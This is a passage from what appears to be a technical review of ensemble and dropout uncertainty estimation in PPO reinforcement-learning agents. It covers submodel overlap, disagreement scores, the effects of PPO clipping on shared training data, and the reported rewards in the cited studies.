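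Keeping the layer width fixed needs no extra memory, but making the submodels more diverse then makes them smaller. At $S = 4$, a submodel of a 64-unit layer has only 16 units, or 23 if the program uses the idle ones. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the same trade-off for multi-input multi-output ensembles, which train several subnetworks inside one network without assigning units to them. Too many subnetworks leave each with too little capacity, and too few give poor diversity. The paper cites earlier work in which three or four subnetworks typically worked best.

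### Varying S on images

Durasov and colleagues tried both approaches. Their simplest test of fixed capacity was a toy problem in which a network had to separate red points from blue ones along two noisy sine waves. Each of the four submodels had 100 hidden units. At $S = 1.1$, where the overlap is 0.83, the network's uncertainty map looked almost like a single network's. As $S$ rose to 2, 3 and 10, the map looked more and more like a deep ensemble's.

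On CIFAR-10, they again fixed $M$, used four masks and raised $S$ from 1 to 4. Accuracy, calibration (how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right) and the detection of house numbers all improved gradually, from the level of a single network towards that of a deep ensemble. The submodels' predictions also became more diverse, measured as the share of differing labels divided by the error rate, and came close to the deep ensemble's diversity. This is the most direct evidence that a larger $S$ helps to detect unfamiliar inputs. The effect is small, however, because the single network's AUROC was only 0.03 below the deep ensemble's. The whole network also grew along with $S$, so the experiment doesn't show how best to use a fixed amount of memory.

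The fixed-width experiments address that question, though they measured accuracy and calibration rather than detection. On CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur and similar corruptions, calibration consistently improved as the overlap decreased. Durasov and colleagues report that Masksembles with $S = 5$ gave results similar to those of a deep ensemble, but their plotted curves for this experiment stop at $S = 3$.

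On ImageNet, the masks began partway through a ResNet-50. These are the results on undamaged images, with the values of $S$ and the share of units that the overlap formula implies:

| Model | Overlap | Implied S | Units each submodel keeps | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 1.2 | 82% | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 2.2 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
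| Masksembles | 0.2 | 3.0 | 33% | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | none | n/a | 100% | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Most of the gain in calibration came from the first step, when the submodels still shared 70% of their units. Reducing the overlap from 0.7 to 0.2 improved calibration by only another 0.01 and lowered accuracy by 0.02. Durasov and colleagues consider an overlap of 0.5 best, which corresponds to $S = 1.5$. On damaged images, calibration matched the deep ensemble from $S = 2$ upwards. For a network of fixed size, an $S$ of about 1.5 to 2 therefore seems a sensible starting point, at least for image classifiers. It's less clear that this range suits a policy with 64 hidden units, which has less spare capacity than a ResNet-50.

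### More submodels in PPO

Bykovets and colleagues varied the number of submodels in PPO agents but report no comparison of different values of $S$. Their results come from a search over settings, with 190 configurations of each method on each of the four simulated robots. In this search, they created unfamiliar states simply by adding random noise to the agent's observations.

More submodels clearly improved the AUROC for both Masksembles and deep ensembles, while reward stayed level or fell slightly. The improvement is consistent with extra submodels mainly reducing noise in the score. The search can't confirm this because it also varied the learning rate, network size and other settings, so configurations with more submodels may have differed in those too. The researchers note that the noisy observations were probably easier to detect than changes to the physics of the simulation.

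They suggest two reasons for the weaker reward. First, each submodel collects a smaller share of the training data, so it learns more from steps that other submodels took. Second, in Masksembles only, each submodel gets fewer units of a fixed-size layer as the number of masks rises. The formulas support the second reason up to a point. In a 64-unit layer at $S = 2$, with no idle units, each submodel has about 43 units with two masks, 34 with four and 32 with eight. Adding more masks hardly shrinks the submodels further, because a mask always keeps at least $1/S$ of the layer. At $S = 4$ the drop is larger, from about 37 units with two masks to 18 with eight.

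Wider layers helped Masksembles most, as expected if masks leave submodels short of units. When Bykovets and colleagues doubled the hidden layers from 64 to 128 units on Ant, only Masksembles earned more reward. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, they compared 64, 96 and 128 units. Masksembles clearly improved with width, MC dropout improved slightly, and the ordinary PPO agent and the deep ensemble hardly changed. The evidence is thin, though, with three runs on Ant for the narrow layers and two for the wide ones. In the main comparison on HalfCheetah, a running robot, the researchers gave Masksembles 384 units per hidden layer and the other methods 256, because they saw no benefit from larger layers for the others.

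For MC dropout, they varied the dropout rate instead. Raising it did not noticeably improve AUROC. Reward was generally better at low rates, and a rate of 0.2 could do well, but reward remained noticeably below the ordinary agent's.

By the overlap formula, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the overlap between two passes from 0.82 to 0.33. Detection should have improved considerably if low overlap were enough, but it did not. Durasov and colleagues attribute the similarity of dropout's submodels to masks that keep changing during training. This happens at any dropout rate, so it would explain why raising the rate did not help much. Another possibility is that a higher rate increases disagreement in familiar and unfamiliar states alike, which would leave the AUROC unchanged.

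The comparison is also a little unfair to dropout. Bykovets and colleagues treat the dropout rate as partly equivalent to the number of submodels, but the variance calculation suggests that the dropout rate affects how much the passes have in common, while the number of passes affects how noisy the score is. The closest equivalent of adding masks would be to run more passes per state, for instance 16 instead of four, which the ablation does not test.

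### Do more masks overlap more?

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents for Noisy Environments*, Singh, Ittoo and colleagues present MASURE, a method that uses Masksembles to make Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, more stable under noise. They give a different reason to avoid using many masks. In a fairly small network, they write, more masks mean more overlap between the submodels' active units, which could make the submodels less diverse. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it.

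Taken literally, the warning conflicts with the formula, which gives an overlap of $1/(2S-1)$ for any number of masks. Whether the warning holds depends on what stays fixed as the number of masks grows. A 64-unit layer with no idle units is a fair test, because MASURE has two hidden layers of 64 units, four masks and $S = 2$.

| Number of masks | Units per submodel at S = 2 | Overlap of two masks at S = 2 | Share of a submodel's units that at least one other submodel uses | Overlap if each submodel must keep exactly 32 units |
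|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.7 | 0.33 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 34.1 | 0.33 | 88% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 32.1 | 0.33 | 99% | 0.33 |
| 16 | 32.0 | 0.33 | 100% | 0.33 |

With $S$ fixed, adding masks doesn't change the average overlap of two masks, but it makes units that belong to only one submodel rare. With two masks, half of each submodel's units belong to it alone, compared with almost none when there are eight. In that sense the intuition is right, and it resembles Durasov and colleagues' argument about dropout.

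The overlap rises with the number of masks only if submodel size and layer width both stay fixed. Two masks of 32 units can divide 64 units without sharing any, but a third mask has to reuse some. Keeping both sizes fixed means lowering $S$ as the number of masks grows. Most of the increase in overlap comes between two and four masks, and Singh and colleagues already use four. Going from four to 16 would raise the overlap only from 0.30 to 0.33. Their ablation on the number of masks was still in progress when they published.

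## How is disagreement turned into one score?

Four submodels give four sets of outputs in every state, but an alarm needs a single number to compare with a threshold. For PPO agents, Bykovets and colleagues mainly use the standard deviation across submodels. If the actions are continuous, submodel $i$ outputs a mean $\mu_j^i(s)$ for each action dimension $j$, such as the torque of one motor. The score takes the standard deviation of the $N$ submodels' means in each dimension, then averages over the $D$ dimensions:

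$$U_{\text{policy}}(s) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \operatorname{std}\left(\mu_j^1(s), \ldots, \mu_j^N(s)\right)$$

For discrete actions the formula is the same, with one logit per action in place of the means. Value uncertainty is the standard deviation of the submodels' estimates of future reward:

$$U_{\text{value}}(s) = \operatorname{std}\left(V^1(s), \ldots, V^N(s)\right)$$

Two other scores use the averaged policy $\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \pi^i(a \mid s)$. One is $1 - \max_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)$, which is high when no action has a high probability. The other is the entropy, $-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log\bar\pi(a \mid s)$.

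### Two states with the same average

A numerical example of the pillar and the strange room needs only four submodels and three actions. In the strange room, two submodels give left a probability close to 1, and the other two give right a probability close to 1.

| State | Submodels | Logits (left, right, straight) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | All four | 3.2, 3.2, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
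| Strange room | 1 and 2 | 3.87, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Strange room | 3 and 4 | 0, 3.87, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 |

The averaged policy is 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in both states. Suppose also that the critics estimate future rewards of 9.9, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.1 at the pillar, and 6, 14, 8 and 12 in the strange room. The scores are then:

| Score | Pillar | Strange room |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability of the averaged policy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
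| Entropy of the averaged policy | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation of the logits, averaged over actions | 0 | 1.29 |
| Standard deviation of the probabilities, averaged over actions | 0 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of the value estimates | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The 1.29 is the average of three standard deviations, 1.94 for left, 1.94 for right and 0 for straight. Any score computed only from the averaged policy is the same for these two states. In Bykovets and colleagues' tests on Atari games, both scores of this kind performed close to chance.

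The entropy of the averaged policy can be split into a part that distinguishes the two states and a part that does not. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, do this for a PPO agent with Monte Carlo dropout. They measure how far each pass is from the average with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The mean of these divergences is their epistemic score, and the mean entropy of the individual passes is their aleatoric score:

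$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi^i\,\|\,\bar\pi)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(\pi^i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} = H(\bar\pi)$$

At the pillar the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.78, while in the strange room they are 0.58 and 0.20. Monteiro and colleagues use the sum, which is the entropy of the averaged policy, to decide when the agent should ask a language model what to do. They do this on purpose, because they expect a language model to help with ties as well. The sum is 0.78 in both places, so the agent would ask for help at the pillar as readily as in the strange room. For detecting unfamiliar states, the epistemic part alone would be better.

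### Spurious spread in the logits

Adding a constant to all of a submodel's logits doesn't change its softmax probabilities. The PPO objective depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so it doesn't push the submodels toward the same constant, even in familiar states.

Suppose constants of 0, 2, −2 and 0 are added to the four submodels' logits at the pillar in the table. The submodels still give identical probabilities, but the standard deviation of their logits is now 1.41 for every action. The pillar therefore scores higher than the strange room, where the submodels do disagree. Subtracting each submodel's average logit from its logits before comparing the submodels would return the pillar's score to 0 and leave the strange room's at 1.29.

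Logits can also exaggerate differences that hardly affect behaviour. A submodel with logits of 5, 0 and 0 chooses left with a probability of 0.987, and one with logits of 10, 0 and 0 does so with a probability of 0.9999, so both almost always go left even though their logits for left differ by 5. This sensitivity may have some benefit, since Deng and colleagues got better detection from raw logits than from probabilities, though with a single policy.

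It is unclear how much of this applies to the Atari results of Bykovets and colleagues, because their main text defines the score using logits, while an appendix describes it as the standard deviation of the action probabilities.

### A divergence under the wrong name

In that test, Bykovets and colleagues compared the submodels in pairs and took the largest difference as the score:

$$\max_{i,j}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^i\,\|\,\pi^j) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^j\,\|\,\pi^i)\right]$$

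They call this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it is a symmetrized KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The symmetrized KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes very large when one submodel gives almost no probability to an action that another favours. In the strange room, the symmetrized KL divergence is 3.64, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two camps is 0.58. Because the score is a maximum, a single odd submodel can also set it. If three submodels chose left and one chose right, the score would still be 3.64.

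For continuous actions, the divergence has a simple form when all submodels use the same variance $v$ in every dimension, as they do in these agents. Take two bell curves $P$ and $Q$ with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Their normalizing constants are equal and cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\|x-\mu_2\|^2 - \|x-\mu_1\|^2}{2v}\right]$$

An action drawn from $P$ has an expected squared distance of $Dv$ from its own mean and of $Dv + \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2$ from the other mean. Therefore

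$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2v}$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same result, so this is also the symmetrized divergence. Bykovets and colleagues get $v\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2$ because they multiply by the variance where they should divide by it and omit a factor of one half. Their score therefore increases with the variance when it should decrease. With means 0.4 apart, the correct divergence is 2 for a variance of 0.04 and 0.5 for a variance of 0.16, since wider curves overlap more.

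The error does not affect their results. Their score for continuous actions is half the distance between the two means, without the variance. Since the variance is the same in every state, this score ranks the states in the same order as the correct divergence would. This would not hold for a policy whose variance depends on the state.

Bykovets and colleagues report that the divergence and the standard deviation gave similar results, within a margin of error, in all their environments. They kept the standard deviation because it is simpler. For continuous actions the similarity is unsurprising, because both scores measure how far apart the means are. It is more informative for discrete actions, where the divergence uses probabilities and so isn't affected by the constants in the logits. If those constants had dominated the standard deviation, the two scores should have ranked the Atari states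 differently, so the logit problem, though real, probably didn't determine these results.

### One number for several motors

Averaging over action dimensions can hide a disagreement that affects only one of them. On a robot with eight motors, a standard deviation of 0.8 in one motor and 0 in the others gives a score of 0.1, the same as a standard deviation of 0.1 in all eight, which may be harmless. Dimensions with larger numerical ranges also contribute more to the score unless they are rescaled first.

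In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) kept the action dimensions separate. They used PPO to train a simulated robot to move among pedestrians by choosing a speed and a change of heading. Under every disturbance they tried, the policy's uncertainty was higher for the heading than for the speed, and they used only the disagreement about heading in their alarm.

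*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) combines the dimensions differently. Each action consists of a steering command and a longitudinal command. Five networks each predict an action, and the score is $a^\top \Sigma\, a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their predictions and $a$ is the agent's action. The score counts only disagreement along the direction of $a$, so disagreement about steering has no effect if the agent isn't steering. Doubling $a$ also quadruples the score, even if the predictions stay the same.

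### What kind of uncertainty do the scores measure?

Bykovets and colleagues link their scores to aleatoric or total uncertainty. "Total" fits the entropy of the averaged policy, which combines the spread within each submodel with the differences between submodels. The standard deviation across submodels leaves out the spread within each one and would usually be called an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

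Flögel and colleagues compute the two parts separately for each action dimension:

$$u_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu^i - \bar\mu)^2 \qquad u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\sigma^i)^2$$

Ordinary PPO learns a single variance setting that doesn't depend on the state, so the aleatoric formula and the entropy of a single continuous policy are the same in every state. Flögel and colleagues therefore added an output for the variance, and used a cap and an extra loss term to keep training stable.

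Even then, "aleatoric" is a loose name, because the formula measures how much the policy varies its own actions rather than randomness in the environment. A policy may vary its actions at the pillar even though nothing in the environment is random. If walking around the random trap is always best, every submodel can do so without varying its actions, however unpredictable the trap is.

Flögel and colleagues tested whether the two scores respond to different causes by disturbing the simulation in four ways. They added noise to the sensors and to the actions, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and made the pedestrians faster or increased their number, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that Monte Carlo dropout could distinguish the causes with the right dropout rate, but the deep ensemble could not because its epistemic score was always high.

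The figures for dropout are less clear. Under sensor noise, the epistemic score for the heading rose about 3.5 times as fast as the aleatoric score, each relative to its undisturbed level. The factor was about 6 with faster pedestrians, as one would hope, but only 2.2 with more pedestrians. Flögel and colleagues point out that every disturbance also made the scenes partly unfamiliar, since the robot had trained with a single pedestrian. Noise can also push the inputs outside the training data, so one can't tell from a high epistemic score whether the sensor or the scene has changed.

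### When several actions are valid

The pillar example assumed that every submodel learns to split its probability evenly, but PPO may not produce such a split. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, describes a choice between pizza, with a reward of 10, and cookies, with a reward of 11. PPO ends up putting practically all its probability on cookies. If two actions are exactly equal, chance may decide which one gets nearly all the probability. Two separately trained submodels could then learn to pass the pillar on opposite sides. Their outputs would look the same as those in the strange room, so no formula that uses only those outputs could tell the two states apart.

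Researchers working on robots that learn from demonstrations have run into the same difficulty. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) warns that ensemble members may each be certain of a different workable strategy, which produces high variance. When the policies output whole sequences of actions, the paths can drift further apart with every step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) finds variance uninformative even for a single policy, because the policy can generate very different actions for the same observation in a successful run. The paper uses entropy instead, on the grounds that the alternatives are usually discrete.

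Entropy still rises with the number of valid options. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) describes a task in which a robot must put two moka pots on a stove, starting with either one. The entropy across sampled plans was much higher than in other tasks, but the uncertainty around the robot's chosen plan was only slightly higher. Using that uncertainty instead of entropy to decide when to replan cut the number of decisions by 14.7%, and the success rate stayed at 75%. The extra entropy had apparently caused unnecessary replanning.

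One score is the average distance between actions sampled from different submodels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a version that compares the main policy's samples with those of each ensemble member. If the samples are independent, this score is above zero even when the submodels are identical. At the pillar, for example, two copies of the same evenly split policy would choose opposite sides about half the time.

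### Counting votes

Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher (2022), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions*, proposed a method for discrete actions that tries to correct for valid alternatives. Each submodel votes for one action, and the score is the variance of the vote counts. With four submodels and four directions, a unanimous vote gives counts of 4, 0, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 3. A tie between two directions gives 1, and one vote for each direction gives 0. A low variance therefore means high uncertainty. The method needs only the chosen actions, so it also works for agents whose internal outputs are inaccessible.

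*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) tested vote counting in a 10 × 10 gridworld. Each agent trained for a million steps with ten randomly placed obstacles, then met a kind of obstacle it had never seen. Vote counting showed high uncertainty around the new obstacle, but also along the diagonals leading to the goal. The agents can't move diagonally, and from those squares a horizontal and a vertical step are equally good, so the votes split even in familiar scenes.

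To remove these false signals, the researchers replaced the new obstacle with a familiar one, counted the votes again and subtracted:

$$\Delta = \text{Var}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{Var}_{\text{new}}$$

On a diagonal square where the vote is a two-way tie in both scenes, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. On a square next to the new obstacle, where a unanimous vote has split among four directions, the difference is 3 − 0 = 3.

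| Method | Unwarned collision with the new obstacle | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty score | 4.16% | none |
| Vote counting | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Vote counting with subtraction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

These are average probabilities over all positions of the agent and the obstacle. Simple vote counting brought most of the benefit, and subtraction reduced the remaining collisions by a further factor of about 1.6. (Eilers and colleagues give the factor as 1.75, which doesn't match their own table.)

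The subtraction step has a serious practical problem because the system must identify the new obstacle as unfamiliar before replacing it, and the score was supposed to do that. If the change is in gravity or friction, there is no object to replace. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable familiar scene to future work.

Counting votes also discards information when the full distributions are available. At the pillar in the first example, two actions each have a probability of about 0.49, so small differences could split the votes two against two, as in the strange room. Comparing the probabilities would distinguish the two states without any correction.

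### What value estimates add

Value uncertainty avoids much of the problem with equally valid actions. If passing the pillar on either side leads to the same reward, the critics can give similar value estimates even when the submodels choose different sides. Value uncertainty can also reveal an unfamiliar state when the submodels all choose the same action. In an unexplored corridor with only one way forward, every submodel may choose to go forward while the critics' estimates of the reward at the end differ widely.

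Bykovets and colleagues propose value uncertainty as a possible stand-in for how often the agent has visited a state, but it is an imperfect one for the simulated robot Ant. Every training episode begins by dropping the robot from slightly above the floor, so the agent has seen this drop thousands of times. Value uncertainty is still substantial at the start of an episode and at other moments when the robot is off the ground. They suggest that any action may be about as good or bad as any other in mid-air. They interpret the score on Ant as partly a measure of physical instability, so an alarm based on it could go off whenever the robot hops.

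Policy and value uncertainty don't always provide independent evidence. In Bykovets and colleagues' recordings, they rose and fell together much more closely in Masksembles agents than in those with dropout, DropConnect or deep ensembles, so combining the two scores would probably help less with Masksembles.

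## What happens when several policies are trained together with PPO?

PPO works best when each policy learns from steps it has just taken itself. Detecting unfamiliar states by disagreement requires submodels that differ, but submodels that differ also act differently, which makes the steps of one less useful for training another. According to Bykovets and colleagues, this trade-off is why it is hard to get both good reward and good detection from PPO agents that use dropout, DropConnect or deep ensembles.

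### A shared pool of steps

Bykovets and colleagues run eight copies of the environment in parallel and assign two to each of four submodels. On Ant, each copy runs for 512 steps per round, so each submodel contributes 1,024 of the 4,096 steps in a batch. All the steps go into one shared buffer, and the program updates all four submodels using policy and value losses computed over the whole buffer. The steps are all recent, but each submodel took only a quarter of them, whereas an ordinary PPO agent would have taken them all.

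The deep ensemble also used the shared buffer, although its four networks could have trained separately. The researchers had found that separately trained PPO policies can become so different that averaging their actions or comparing their value estimates no longer makes sense. Training on the same steps was supposed to prevent this.

### Learning from another submodel's action

For each recorded step, PPO maximizes

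$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio $r$ below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. When a policy learns from its own step, $r$ starts at 1 and changes only as the weights change. PPO implementations usually store the probability the acting policy gave its action, so if submodel 2 learns from a step submodel 1 took, $r$ compares two different policies from the start.

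Suppose submodel 1 passes the pillar on the left with a probability of 0.8 and submodel 2 does so with a probability of 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a step to the left has these effects:

| Acting submodel | Learning submodel | Ratio | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | Left becomes more probable (weight 0.5) | No update |
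| 2 | 1 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | No update | Left becomes less probable (weight 2) |

Once the probability ratio is outside the clipping range, PPO blocks updates that would move the learning submodel further from the acting one, but allows updates that bring them closer. If positive and negative advantages are equally common, clipping blocks about half of the updates outside the range. The rest pull the submodels together, which should reduce the diversity that detection needs. Clipping also doesn't limit an update's weight when the ratio is high and the advantage is negative, so a ratio of 10 would give an update ten times the weight of a policy's first update from its own step.

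With many motors, even small differences between submodels can push the ratio out of range. Suppose two submodels each draw actions for eight motors from bell curves of equal width, and their means differ by 0.18 standard deviations for each motor. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Bykovets and colleagues used on Ant, only about 15% of the first submodel's actions would have a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 for the second. Clipping would block around 42% of the second submodel's updates from the first one's actions. This is an inference from the objective, since the researchers did not measure the ratios in their agents.

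*SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024) uses a similar scheme, training several PPO policies in separate groups of environments. A leader policy learns from every policy's data, while the other policies, called followers, learn only from their own. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) measured the leader's ratios on the followers' steps in SAPG. Their average distance from 1 was 0.89 when a simulated hand had to turn a cube and 0.61 when a robot arm with a hand had to reorient an object.

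They also computed the *effective sample size*, which is lower when a few steps with high ratios dominate the batch. It was 2% of the actual number of steps for the cube and 11% for the arm, so most of the pooled data contributed very little to the leader's training.

Shitanda and colleagues also show how the ratio depends on the distance between two policies. For actions drawn from the acting policy,

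$$\mathbb{E}\,|1-r| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{acting}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{learning}})}$$

For the two submodels at the pillar, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 0.82, so the bound is nearly exact. Keeping the policies close therefore guarantees ratios near 1 but also limits how much they can disagree.

The advantage estimates have a similar problem. They depend on the rewards that followed an action, and so on what the acting submodel did next. Going left may have led to a high reward for submodel 1 because it then took the north corridor, while submodel 2 would have turned back. Singla and colleagues reduce this effect when training the critic. For another policy's steps, the target is the immediate reward plus the learning policy's own value estimate for the next state, so it doesn't depend on the other policy's later actions.

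### Combining the submodels' actions

During training, one submodel chooses the action in each environment. After training, Bykovets and colleagues combine all four submodels. For discrete actions, each submodel votes for its most probable action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes, breaking ties at random. In preliminary tests, sampling from the averaged probabilities worked slightly worse than voting. For continuous actions, the agent uses the average of the submodels' means.

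Combining submodels this way earned the following rewards, averaged over three training runs:

| Environment | Ordinary PPO | Masksembles | MC dropout | MC DropConnect | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,057 | 2,674 | 2,015 | 652 | 713 |
| Ant | 5,190 | 4,885 | 2,471 | 1,611 | 989 |
| Walker2d | 2,959 | 2,328 | 657 | 859 | 129 |
| Swimmer | 179 | 151 | 78 | 49 | 26 |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 3,524 | 3,445 | 3,005 | 123 |
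| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 1,856 | 2,169 | 1,697 | 210 |
| Berzerk | 584 | 648 | 562 | 638 | 260 |
| Space Invaders | 866 | 587 | 707 | 760 | 270 |

Masksembles earned less than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight environments, and its average across all eight was 86% of the ordinary agent's reward. The table therefore doesn't support the abstract's description of Masksembles as "matching the performance of original RL agents". The shortfall was 6% on Ant but 32% on Space Invaders, where both dropout methods did better than Masksembles. Masksembles earned more than the ordinary agent only on Berzerk, by 11%. With three runs per method and no margins of error, a gap that small could be chance.

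The claim has some support, though. The settings came from a library that had tuned them for ordinary PPO agents, which put Masksembles at a disadvantage (except on HalfCheetah, where it had wider layers than the others). When the researchers searched over settings, the best Masksembles runs often performed almost as well as the ordinary agent. The claim is therefore more accurate for carefully tuned Masksembles agents than for Masksembles as a drop-in replacement. Bykovets and colleagues acknowledge that performance drops in some environments.

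Combining submodels did not reliably increase reward. A single random Masksembles submodel earned more than the combination in four environments and less in the other four. On Ant, the single submodel earned 5,746, more than the ordinary agent.

### Why did the deep ensemble fail?

On Ant, the deep ensemble scored 989 whether its four networks acted together or one network chosen at random acted alone, so the failure must have come from the training rather than from averaging the actions. A robot standing still would score roughly the same, because the simulator gives about one point per step for not falling over and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

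Bykovets and colleagues suspect that the shared buffer doesn't suit PPO, because the differences between the networks keep them from converging. Masksembles used the same buffer without failing. Its submodels share weights, so an update to one also changes the others, which probably keeps their ratios closer to 1.

Five policies were also trained separately, each for a quarter of the usual number of environment steps but with four times as many passes over every batch. Leaving out one policy at a time gave five ensembles of four.

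| Environment | One policy acting alone | Four policies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 445 | 436 |
| Swimmer | 171 | 0.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,474 | 1,089 |
| Space Invaders | 434 | 402 |

Individually, the Swimmer policies were nearly as good as the ordinary agent, which earned 179, but together they hardly moved the robot. Bykovets and colleagues attribute this to averaging policies that were never synchronized, which made the behaviour incoherent. Swimmer moves by bending back and forth, so two good policies could be half a cycle apart. When one applies a torque of +1 and the other −1, the average is 0. At the pillar, averaging a left turn and a right turn would send the agent straight into it.

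The independent policies avoid the ratio problem because each learns only from its own steps. But they can settle on different behaviour, so they may disagree even in familiar states. Their detection scores were also mostly poor. The evidence is limited because any two of the five ensembles share three policies. The Atari figures are also hard to compare with the main results because each independent policy trained for three or four million steps, while the main agents' listed total was one million.

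Disagreement between independently trained policies could still be used as a score. One policy could act while the others only supply predictions for comparison, which would avoid incoherent actions. But this arrangement wouldn't make the policies agree on familiar states.

### Dropout masks that change between acting and learning

A version of the ratio problem also occurs within a single network that uses MC dropout. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) point out in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that the agent acts with one random mask, but the policy update for that step uses another.

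In the earlier example of the five-unit policy, the probability of going left was 0.98 with one mask and 0.27 with another. If the agent goes left with the first mask and the update uses the second, the ratio is 0.27 before any weight has changed. If it goes right, the ratio is about 41. Some PPO implementations also stop updating when the new policy seems to have moved too far from the old one. Hausknecht and Wagener found that the change of masks often triggered this limit immediately, so the agent learned nothing. They had to disable the limit to train ordinary dropout agents.

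Their remedy, *consistent dropout*, stores the mask with each step and uses it again in the update. One can justify this by treating the mask $m$ as part of the action:

$$\pi_\theta(a, m \mid s) = p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$$

The probability of drawing a mask, $p(m)$, doesn't depend on the weights. It therefore drops out of the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a, m \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$$

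Using the stored mask therefore gives an unbiased policy gradient. Averaging over many new masks at update time would also be correct in principle, but even with 100 masks per step, the estimates were so noisy that learning was highly unstable.

These are the rewards of PPO agents with fresh and stored masks, relative to an agent without dropout:

| Environment | Fresh masks, rate 0.1 | Stored masks, rate 0.1 | Fresh masks, rate 0.5 | Stored masks, rate 0.5 |
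|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Walker2d | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Beamrider | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Breakout | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

Storing the masks helped greatly on the simulated robots (the first three rows), but results on the Atari games were mixed. The Seaquest figures mean little because every agent played that game badly.

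Bykovets and colleagues drew a new mask for every prediction, which probably explains much of the reward their dropout agents lost. Those agents earned 66% of the ordinary agent's reward on HalfCheetah and 22% on Walker2d. Hausknecht and Wagener found similar figures, 61% and 27%, with fresh masks at a dropout rate of 0.1. The close match is partly luck, since the training runs differed in length by a factor of 100. Bykovets and colleagues' dropout agents also lost much less reward on Atari games than on robots, which is less consistent with the losses on Beamrider and Breakout.

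Masksembles may have the same mismatch. If updates assign masks at random, as in Durasov and colleagues' image classifiers, three steps in four are updated under a different mask from the one used to choose the action. It isn't clear why Masksembles loses so much less reward on the robots. Perhaps a network can learn to give nearly the same action probabilities under four fixed masks, but not under a new random mask at every pass.

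An easy remedy for Masksembles would be to store which mask was used to choose each action. Each submodel would then learn directly only from its own steps, although updates to shared weights would still affect the others. Neither paper tests this, and Hausknecht and Wagener did not measure how stored masks affect the detection of unfamiliar states. They found that agents trained with stored masks received more reward when dropout was off during evaluation, by 2% on average at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 46% at 0.5. An agent could therefore act with dropout off and use the random passes only for its uncertainty score.

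### The curse of diversity

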